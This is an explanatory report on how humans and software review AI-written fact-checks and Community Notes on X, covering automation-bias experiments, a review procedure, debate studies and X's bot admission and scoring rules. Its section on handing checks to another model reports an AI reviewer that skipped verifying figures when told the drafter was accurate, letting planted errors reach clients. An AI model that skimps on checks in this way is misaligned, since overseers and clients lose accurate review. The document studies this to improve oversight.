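These results are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence back to aviation and equipment monitoring, where users missed problems that an automated system had failed to flag and also acted on its bad advice. More recent studies have found the same tendency in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for the result.

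In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could choose the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, about 77% of figures from the wrong cell of the table, and 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

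A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of mistake. The same people, in the same few minutes, caught four in five mistakes of one kind and fewer than one in three of another. For corrections, this suggests that raters will reliably notice a wrong date they can check against the post, but will often miss a wrong claim about the law or a misleading reading of a statistic. An average catch rate is therefore of little use without knowing which mistakes the model tends to make.

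Effort also affected reviewers' decisions. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong, and they called fewer suggestions wrong than the other half did. Bengio and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence that people let errors pass to save work, but the same people also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so the extra work seems to discourage good and bad rejections alike. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the typing requirement made no difference to accuracy in the researchers' fuller statistical analysis.

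Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but these participants did no better than the others. The bonus was only £0.75, and the researchers also suspect that people were already trying and that the hard tables were too hard for them. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, people spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

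The evidence is divided on whether a good record makes reviewers careless. According to Bengio and colleagues, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and found no effect on how people handled the next seven. But an editor who has used the same drafting tool for a year has seen hundreds of its drafts, and an experiment that varied only three suggestions can't show how that much experience affects reviewing.

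Participants' attitudes to AI did predict how they reviewed. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI in a survey a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of it caught more mistakes, rejected more correct suggestions and were more accurate overall. They were more accurate partly because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the same scepticism could easily make reviewers less accurate. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the system less relied more on the evidence, though the association was weak.

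People defer to advice from other people as well as from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. An editor checking a trusted colleague's copy could make the same mistake.

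### Does expertise protect?

Professional fact-checkers might do better than crowdworkers. The most useful evidence on whether expertise helps comes from medicine, where researchers can compare specialists' judgments with a known answer.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the radiologists rated a smaller share of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

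| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, working in their own speciality, got more than half of these cases wrong. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system with that error rate.

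Other medical studies disagree about how much experience protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's markings. Where the system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the markings. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without the markings. This shows that experts can resist wrong suggestions, but the study had too few readers to show that they usually do.

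Older research found that computer help can hurt the best readers most. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, in which software prompts readers to look at possible abnormalities. The share of real cases found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cases apart and fell by 14.5 points among the six best. Strong readers have less to gain from such prompts and more to lose by deferring to them. Working with AI may also erode skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it.

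Fact-checkers might defer to the model less than radiologists do, because they are trained largely to doubt what they read and trace it to its source. Nobody appears to have tested this by planting mistakes in AI-written drafts and counting the ones that professional fact-checkers, or raters on X, miss. Research on fact-checkers has mostly addressed other questions, such as what they need an AI tool to explain (*Show Me the Work*, 2025).

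The closest tests of this question used crowdworkers and a few journalists. *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* describes an experiment on detecting disinformation with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, in which explanations made the AI system seem more useful and easier to understand. *Beyond Transparency*, a related study, also found this, but explanations did not consistently improve how well people and the AI performed together. A reviewer may therefore like a tool's explanations without catching more of its mistakes.

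### Distrust of good drafts

Reviewers also reject AI text that is right. Warren and colleagues' participants declined to use 27% of the right verdicts, and Kim and colleagues' participants disagreed with 20% to 33% of the right answers, depending on what accompanied the answers. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no explanation or no links, although such omissions may have nothing to do with whether an answer is true.

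Reviewers' own knowledge can also mislead them. When participants in Si and colleagues' study rejected a correct explanation, they had usually relied on personal knowledge or guessed. One remembered a tour of Alcatraz and wrongly concluded that well-behaved inmates had been allowed to use a music room. When participants who also had the passages made this mistake, it was most often because they had misread them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Raters could easily reject a technically correct note on a subject they only half understand.

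Some people distrust machines simply for being machines. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall. Roy and colleagues mention a similar finding, that people punish a machine expert more heavily than a human expert with the same error rate. Familiarity with AI may change this. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, used national security scenarios. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

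A group of reviewers can both distrust the model and defer to it, and so can one person on different drafts. Si and colleagues' participants accepted most wrong explanations but also rejected 13% of the right ones. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore make them reject more good drafts as well as more bad ones, without making them better at telling the two apart.

### From the laboratory to editors and raters

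None of these figures can be used as the catch rate for a newsroom or for X, but some differences between the laboratory and real review bias them in a known direction.

In the laboratory experiments, between a fifth and rather more than half of the models' answers were wrong, which is more than one would expect from a good drafting program today. Reviewers who rarely see mistakes may watch for them less closely. Newer models' mistakes may also be harder to spot, because participants often caught wrong explanations that contradicted themselves, and a better model will presumably contradict itself less often. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a mid-sized open model, so their error rates are out of date, but people's readiness to believe a fluent paragraph is less likely to have changed.

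Most participants also only had to judge whether an answer was true or false. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often a reviewer would notice missing context or an unusable source. Singh and colleagues found these faults to be more common than factual errors in AI-written notes.

Editors have several advantages over the participants. They can search the web, call someone or put a draft aside until the next day, whereas Kim and colleagues asked participants not to do their own searches and Warren and colleagues gave theirs a time limit. An editor's name and employer are also attached to the result, and accountability affects automation bias. These advantages help only if editors use them. An editor who reads a draft, finds it plausible and approves it does much the same as Si and colleagues' participants.

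Raters on X resemble the participants more closely, since they are mostly lay people and decide quickly. But they choose what to rate, and may know more about those subjects than a crowdworker knows about a random claim. They may also care more about which side wins. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) found that lay people's judgments of truthfulness often agree with experts' and improve with experience. But an AI-written note also shows raters the model's conclusion, which can influence everyone who reads it.

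This matters because a crowd corrects individual mistakes only under certain conditions. If eleven raters judge independently, a majority vote decides whether to publish a note, and each rater catches 80% of wrong notes of a certain kind, the group will catch about 99% of them. If each rater catches 35%, the group will catch only about 15%, because most raters will usually be wrong together. Voting would make a crowd nearly perfect at spotting confused digits but worse than a single reader at spotting the conceptual mistakes that Beck and colleagues' participants tended to miss. X's algorithm requires more than a simple majority, so these numbers don't describe it, but under any rule, agreement among raters who tend to miss the same mistakes is weak evidence that a note is correct. Beck and colleagues also point out that when several people have seen the same AI suggestion, their agreement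 can make their work look more accurate than it is.

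## How should a reviewer check a draft, and what helps?

People tend to trust a fluent draft without opening its sources, so a good review routine has to include checking the evidence and looking for mistakes that a quick reading misses.

Fact-checking organisations' published rules on AI mostly specify who must check a draft and leave the method to the reviewer. The Croatian outlet Faktograf's *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025) requires the person who used an AI system to review its output, and an editor to verify journalistic material again. Faktograf's journalists may use AI to help with a fact-check but not to make the final assessment of accuracy. Full Fact promises to fully verify any research done with AI before using it. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) keeps journalists responsible for everything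 they publish, and asks for safeguards and regular monitoring where a chatbot's answers reach readers unreviewed. Fengler's *Fact-Checking* describes a study of 18 fact-checking organisations' guidelines, which often prohibit automated content production altogether.

### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below begin with the questions that can end a review early. Wording comes last because the earlier steps often change what a correction can claim. Each step addresses a fault found in real AI-written corrections, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

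1. Restate in one sentence what the post asserts, as its audience would read it. Do this before reading the draft, which may already have narrowed the claim to something easier to refute. X's note on the Los Angeles vote count described the screenshot correctly and missed the accusation.

2. Decide whether the post needs a correction. Jokes, wishes and opinions don't. For the rest, fact-checkers weigh public interest, urgency, possible harm and whether anyone can verify the claim at all, according to Bozkurt and colleagues. The reviewer should also ask whether they would correct the same post from the other side. FactCheckNI's *Code of Principles*, which restates the Northern Irish organisation's commitments to the IFCN, promises the same standard and process for every check.

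3. Open every source and find the passage that supports each sentence of the draft. A link that works and leads to the right subject proves very little. If no passage supports a sentence, the reviewer has to find one elsewhere or cut the sentence.

4. Check the dates of the post, the event and the evidence, since an accurate source may be out of date, and search again if hours have passed.

5. Trace any picture or video to its earliest copy, and compare the place and date with what the post and the draft say. The text of a draft gives no sign that the model has misjudged an image.

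6. Test whether the verdict is stronger than the evidence. A tool for academic research described in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) sorts claims into supported, partial, contradicted and missing, and its instructions state that missing evidence is not contradiction. Reviewers can borrow those labels. "False" requires evidence against the claim, and a failed search for evidence in its favour isn't enough.

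7. Read the wording as a supporter of the poster would. Loaded words give that reader a reason to dismiss the correction, and so does silence about the part of the post that was true. The objection a supporter would raise first is often the context that the draft left out.

### One draft from start to finish

The following example is illustrative. The town, the post and the draft are invented, and the draft contains two planted errors.

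On 3 March a local influencer posts a photograph of an ambulance stuck in traffic beside an empty bus lane. The caption reads: "Since the bus lanes opened, ambulances in Calderby take twice as long to reach you. The council knows." A model drafts this note, with a link to the ambulance service's statistics: "Ambulance response times in Calderby have not doubled. They averaged 8.1 minutes in January, against 7.9 minutes a year earlier, according to the ambulance service. Ambulances are allowed to use the bus lanes."

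The reviewer begins with the post, whose readers will conclude that the new lanes are delaying ambulances and that the council is hiding it. The council's intent would be hard to check, but response times are on record. The subject also affects public safety, and the poster isn't joking, so the reviewer continues.

The link works and the page contains both figures, but they are in the row for the whole county. Calderby's own row gives 9.4 minutes for January and 9.0 a year earlier. This is the planted source error, and a reviewer who only checked that the numbers appeared on the page would have missed it. The page contains nothing about bus lanes, but the reviewer finds the council's traffic rules, which allow ambulances to use them.

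Before correcting the numbers, the reviewer checks the dates and learns from a council notice that the lanes opened on 10 February. January's figures therefore can't show how the lanes affected response times, whichever row they come from. This is the planted context error, and it is harder to catch because the opening date appears in neither the cited page nor the draft. Correcting the row alone would have made every sentence of the note true, but the note still wouldn't have answered the post.

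The photograph turns out to be genuine. A local reporter published the earliest copy on 12 February, and the shopfronts match the street. A note casting doubt on it would have been wrong, and supporters of the person who posted it would have noticed at once.

The reviewer then checks the verdict, that response times "have not doubled". The ambulance service will publish February's figures on 14 March, so there is no public evidence yet on whether response times have doubled since the bus lanes opened. The claim belongs under "missing", and the note should not say "have not doubled". Reading as a supporter, the reviewer also sees that "ambulances are allowed to use the bus lanes" is relevant but looks evasive beside a picture of an ambulance that isn't using them. The revised note reads: "The ambulance service has not yet published response times for Calderby since the bus lanes opened on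 10 February. The figures are due on 14 March. The council's rules allow ambulances to use the lanes."

This note is weaker than the original, and a reviewer could reasonably hold it until 14 March. A professional fact-checker would probably phone the ambulance service, and editing the draft carefully is no substitute for that call.

### A working case: DiResta's election bot

DiResta runs a bot for the 2026 midterms and approves drafts that several models have written and checked. Her account of this work shows why the third step is harder for a program than it sounds.

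Official websites have the answers for some simple election claims, such as those about when polling places close or what identification a voter needs, but state and local government sites frequently block automated retrieval. Social platforms do too, so the bot may be unable to fetch an official's explanation of a suspicious-looking incident on Facebook or X, even though anybody can read it there. The bot could get posts from X if DiResta paid for access. Otherwise it has to wait until a journalist, fact-checker or aggregator repeats the information somewhere it can reach.

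Her bot therefore often relies on second-hand evidence even when the original is public. A reviewer should open the cited page and also look for the official statement, since the model may have cited a news report only because it found nothing better. If the same block keeps the bot from finding any evidence, a reviewer with an ordinary browser may be able to find what the draft needs in a minute.

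Rumours about something that has just happened are harder to check, because someone who knows about the events has to investigate them first. DiResta points out that such rumours sometimes turn out to be true, and that on Election Day the officials who know the answer are busy running the election. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website where it used its contacts to answer viral allegations quickly. Without such a source, the bot and the person approving its notes can do little but wait.

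DiResta recognises old rumour plots that return with new names and places. A reviewer without her background would presumably approve worse notes from the same bot. Counting the drafts she stopped or changed, and recording why, would show how much her review adds to the models' checks on one another.

### Judging first, and hearing both sides

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, lists this among the methods that earlier research found to work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) raises more doubts about compulsory checks in professional work, because they can use up scarce time, become a formality, or strengthen a person's attachment to a mistaken first view.

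An experiment on contested claims gives some idea of how much protection a first judgment offers. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged whether claims about the disease were true or false. The claims came from a set of 121 for which experts had established the answers from journal articles. Participants first recorded an answer and a confidence rating. In half of the 896 sessions, they then questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. In the other half, two AI advisers argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either. All the advisers were GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

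The debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Combining the paper's counts of sessions shows that the single adviser's average is made up of two very different results.

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers, one on each side | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
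| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

All of these people had committed to an answer in advance, but when they had been right and the adviser then argued for the wrong answer, only about half kept their view. The final 37% is close to the 35% that Si and colleagues found among people who read a wrong explanation without judging first. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Rahman and colleagues had no group that skipped the first judgment. Judging first may therefore still have helped somewhat, though it clearly didn't fully protect people from a persuasive model.

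Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after debates than after sessions with a single adviser, though that difference could be chance. In the published version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and put the advantage of debate at 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

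However, the comparison favors debate, because no newsroom would use a drafting model that was wrong half the time. At the rates in the table, judges would have been more accurate overall with a single adviser than with debate if the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time and they treated it the same way. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations involved the same trade-off. Debate therefore seems best suited to drafts that somebody already has reason to doubt. It is also slow. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes each, far longer than a volunteer is likely to spend on a note.

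A newer experiment also found that debate improved people's accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five arrangements, on little-known scientific and technological subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief. In the debate arrangement, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote short arguments for opposite statements. After reading them, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single adviser again made no clear difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% would still be a poor score for a reviewer.

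Li and colleagues have proposed a version for Community Notes in which one model attacks a note, checking its sources for misrepresentation and looking for counter-evidence, another defends it, and the rater decides between them. This is closer to reviewing than either experiment, in which people judged bare claims and had no draft to approve or repair. It remains a proposal, and whether it would help depends largely on whether the attacking model finds the real fault. A rater may also reject a sound note after reading a confident attack on it.

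People don't all check claims in the same order. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool for checking statistical claims that offered automatic verdicts and let them explore the data directly. Some asked the AI first and confirmed its answer by hand, some began with the data, and some did both in parallel. Participants mostly used charts of the data to audit the AI's conclusions. The study was exploratory and let people choose their own method, so it can't show which order catches more mistakes. Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed, which is reasonable only if the tools don't share the same mistake.

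### A second reviewer

Fact-checking organisations traditionally guard against a careless first reading by having someone else review the draft. Full Fact uses two senior reviewers, and Faktograf uses an editor. How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independently they work. An editor who sees a colleague's approval attached to the draft may sign it without checking it.

Carro and colleagues compared discussion with voting. After reading a debate, some participants discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so the discussion did not improve their accuracy. The researchers then combined individual answers into group votes, which were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident answers counted for more.

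The paper presents voting as the best arrangement. With voting, the groups' accuracy was nearly 20 points higher than before the debate, but voting itself added only one to four of those points, because the average individual was already right 61.3% of the time after the debate. The evidence supports keeping reviewers apart until each has decided. It gives much less support to the idea that a second opinion greatly improves the result, at least among non-experts judging unfamiliar subjects.

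Confidence may be a better guide to where a second reviewer is needed. When people rated their confidence at 75 or higher out of 100, 74% of their answers were right. A newsroom could ask reviewers how sure they are and send the approvals they are unsure about to a colleague, who would look at the post and the sources before seeing the first decision. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, which would miss mistakes that reviewers made confidently.

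### Planting errors on purpose

A reviewer who approves a hundred drafts in a row may be working with an excellent model or may have stopped reading. An organisation can find out which by planting mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test, in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of the errors that moved a score by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. They disagreed with the wrong assessments much more than with the correct ones, but revised their own ratings at similarly low rates in both cases (21% and 17%). A test for reviewers of corrections should therefore record whether they stopped or repaired the draft, since a reviewer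 can have doubts about a draft and still approve it.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors show only how well people detect the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Changing a date is much easier than writing a note that answers the wrong question, so a lazily designed test would contain mostly simple errors and overstate reviewers' skill. A small test is also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

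Planting errors in drafts to test reviewers suits a newsroom better than a crowd. A newsroom's software can block a planted draft from publication if the reviewer misses the error. On X, planting errors would mean showing false notes to thousands of volunteers, any of whom could take a screenshot, as happened with the note on the "No Kings" protest. The published evidence comes from other tasks, such as grading videos and reading tables, and doesn't show whether fact-checkers in a newsroom stay alert for longer when they know that some drafts contain planted errors.

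### Handing the check to another model

Early on, fact-checkers thought of using AI to critique their work. For *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 fact-checking organisations between October 2023 and January 2024. One interviewee described a Sudanese newsroom that was developing a way to use a model to search finished articles for inaccurate assumptions. Current models can do this far better.

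In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If the same holds for corrections, a human reviewer can add most by looking for missing context, which is also one of the most common faults in AI-written notes. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a person who combines the systems' results may also have to sort through many wrong complaints.

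A model that can find errors may still not look for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, taken from official filings. The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each error that reached the client as ten hours. With those values, checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

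Lijo then planted an error in 30% of a set of 40 drafts. When he told the reviewing model the true rate, it checked every figure and no error got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of those briefs. Across the experiment, the model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors that got through were ones it hadn't looked up.

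In another set of reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified without checking anything, and errors reached the client in 17.5% of the briefs.

The model was arguably doing what its instructions implied, since 3% is below the point at which they made checking worthwhile. Lijo also tested only one reviewing model, in a small study with planted errors, and he states that the result is not direct evidence about people. But an organisation could easily create the same conditions by accident, perhaps just by telling the checking model that the drafting model is highly accurate or asking it to save time. It is safer to leave out any claim about the drafter's record, require the checking model to open every source, and use software to confirm that it did.

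Checking with a second model can also be a waste. In a separate comparison without planted errors, Lijo's reviewing model checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no mistakes. Drafting with a cheaper model and reviewing the result cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone. An organisation can justify skipping checks in such a case only after it has fully checked enough drafts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are wrong, it needs about 300 checked drafts with no errors, and a clean record on financial figures would not show that drafts about election rumours are reliable.

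When several AI models check one another, as in DiResta's bot, they may help more if they come from different developers. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, panels of seven different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing a question. Panels made up of copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion, though the difference could be due to chance. The copies tended to conform to the majority whether or not it was right, and copies that had been right changed their answers more often than copies that had been wrong. A note approved by several copies of one model may therefore have had little more scrutiny than a note approved by one copy.

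## How does crowd review decide which AI-written notes appear on X?

Few volunteers on X will open every source and trace every picture, so the review process also depends heavily on software. Software controls which bots may write notes, which posts they may write about and how many notes they may submit. After volunteers rate a note, more software turns their ratings into a score that determines whether the note is shown.

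### How a bot gains entry

An AI note writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and the account can't already belong to a Community Notes contributor. At first the bot can only submit practice notes, which raters don't see. It has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent submissions before it can write notes for raters to judge, according to Miller and colleagues.

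The first check requires at least 95% of the notes to have working links, so up to two of the 50 can fail. The second uses a program trained on past notes and ratings to look for harassment and abuse. At least 98% of the notes must pass, so at most one can fail.

The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on raters' past verdicts and the reasons they gave. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. X compares the scores of the bot's 50 notes with those of notes that have gained helpful status. At least 15 must score above the weakest fifth of the helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score as low as the weakest twentieth. A bot can therefore be admitted even if 35 of its 50 notes score no better than the weakest fifth of the notes X has shown to the public.

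Of the 65 bot accounts that had begun the process by mid-2026, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Only five of the other 52 failed, all on the third check. Of the 47 that passed, 32 published at least one note for raters and 15 published none.

None of these checks measures whether a note is true. A working link can lead to a page that contradicts the note or is about the wrong place. The draft about ambulances in Calderby, which used county figures and a neutral tone, would probably have passed all three. The checks also don't measure whether the post needed correcting, although raters complain most about unnecessary notes. According to X's developer documentation, the bot itself answers the yes-or-no question in each submission about whether its sources are trustworthy.

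Developers can also use ClaimOpinion to score a draft before submitting it. A program can write several versions and submit the highest-scoring one, as X's own AI writer does. This probably makes notes more to the point. But the more a program selects for this score, the less useful a high score is as evidence of anything else, including accuracy.

The checks apply only to bots that use X's official interface for AI writers. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review found other automated accounts in Community Notes. One, called "Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe", had written more than 50,000 notes in a year that warned users about deceptive websites.

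### Which posts a bot can write about

Human contributors can write a note on any post, but AI note writers must choose from four lists of candidate posts, which X calls feeds. A post usually enters the largest feed first, after a weak signal such as a question to Grok, and moves into smaller feeds as explicit requests for a note accumulate. X also considers whether a requester's earlier requests led to helpful notes. The figures below are from Miller and colleagues and cover four weeks of June 2026.

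| Feed | What gets a post in | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with helpful human-written notes that it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One weaker signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

A new bot can use only the Small feed. Posts there are the most likely to need a note, but half of them are more than ten hours old. The XXL feed is much faster, and a tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes of publication. Even that feed did not include about 27% of the posts on which humans wrote a helpful note, so no bot using X's interface could have written about them.

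Bots earn access to the larger feeds through their results with raters, which X measures by the status of each note.

### Three statuses and a daily allowance

Every note that raters can judge has one of three statuses. Only "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH) makes a note public. "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH) means the ratings led to a negative verdict. All other notes have the status "Needs More Ratings" (NMR), and most notes never leave it.

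The third status, Needs More Ratings (NMR), has a misleading name because it covers two kinds of note. Some have hardly been rated. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful, and in June 2026, 54% of NMR notes had fewer than ten. The others had enough ratings in principle, but the raters had not reached the kind of agreement that X requires.

X uses the three statuses to calculate a bot's hit rate:

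(CRH − CRNH) / (CRH + CRNH + NMR)

If 18 of a bot's 100 notes became Helpful, 4 became Not Helpful and 78 still need ratings, its hit rate is (18 − 4) / 100, or 14%. Each Not Helpful note cancels one Helpful note, while notes that still need ratings count only toward the total number of notes.

The hit rate determines how many notes the bot may submit each day. A rate of 5% allows 15 notes, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. The allowance rises steadily between those points, so the bot in the example could submit 170. A bot that raises its hit rate from 10% to 20% and uses its whole allowance increases its net gain from about 5 Helpful notes a day to about 100.

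X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that bots aren't penalised for writing about posts that few people see. To respond to sudden drops in quality, X cuts a bot's limit to five notes a day if raters reject three of its last five decided notes, and to two if they reject eight of the last ten. A bot with fewer than 20 notes can submit ten a day. No bot can exceed five times its recent daily average, though this cap is never lower than five notes.

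A bot's access to feeds depends on the same results. The Large and XL feeds require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of the bot's notes rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the past 90 days.

These standards are high compared with what people achieve. Among human-written notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. A bot with that hit rate would be limited to about five notes a day.

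A bot's quota depends on its hit rate, which measures raters' approval. A false note that raters like therefore raises the quota, while an accurate note lowers it if many people rate the note and can't agree. This gives an operator who wants a larger quota a reason to avoid subjects on which raters seldom agree, even when the posts are badly wrong.

### What raters see

The people who rate AI-written notes meet different entry requirements from the AI note writers. According to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, the program admits people who have used X for at least six months, have confirmed a phone number and have no rule violations on their record. New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They earn "rating impact" points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't, and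 they can write notes once they reach five points. AI note writers write notes without ever having rated any.

Purple text on contributors' rating form and on the note's detail page labels notes that came through the AI interface as AI-generated. Miller and colleagues mention no such label under the post itself, where most readers would encounter the note. Telling raters that AI wrote a note is fair to them, but their ratings can then reflect their opinion of AI as well as of the note.

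Raters choose one of the three ratings on the form and can add tags to explain their choice. The tags for helpful notes include a direct response to the claim, important context, clear writing, good sources and unbiased language. The critical tags cover problems such as incorrect information, missing or unreliable sources, missed key points, opinion or speculation, argumentative language, or a note that isn't needed. These tags cover most of the faults a careful reviewer looks for, but raters have to find the faults themselves.

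### How ratings become a score

In its first year, the program used simple majorities, so a large enough group of like-minded people could publish a note by voting for it together. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), Twitter replaced majority rule with the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022 and told contributors through a banner on the rating page. The new method, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), let the platform discount support that came only from like-minded people.

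The algorithm treats a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then tries to predict each rating with this formula:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that rater u gives note n, and the terms on the right have these meanings:

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. A person who approves of nearly everything has a high value.
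- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Each is a number above or below zero. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up; if they are on opposite sides, it goes down.
- i_n is what remains: how helpful people find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoints. This is the helpfulness score.

The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, without data on who is on the left or the right. It gives similar numbers to people who rate the same notes in the same way. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses the size of a note's viewpoint number, f_n, to measure how far the note polarises its raters. X gives each rater and note only one such number, to avoid mistaking noise for patterns. However, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) argue in *Two Fault Lines* that raters also divide along a second line,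 which they interpret as trust in institutions.

A note generally needs a score of at least 0.40 to become Helpful, a threshold that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also gives. The cut-off for Not Helpful is −0.05, but it is lower for notes that divide raters.

A small example shows how the score differs from an average. Suppose ten people rate two notes, and eight have a viewpoint of +1 while two have a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.3 and assume that all ten are equally lenient, with i_u at zero. Real scoring estimates all these numbers together from many millions of ratings.

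| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight raters at +1 | 8 helpful | 4 helpful, 4 somewhat helpful |
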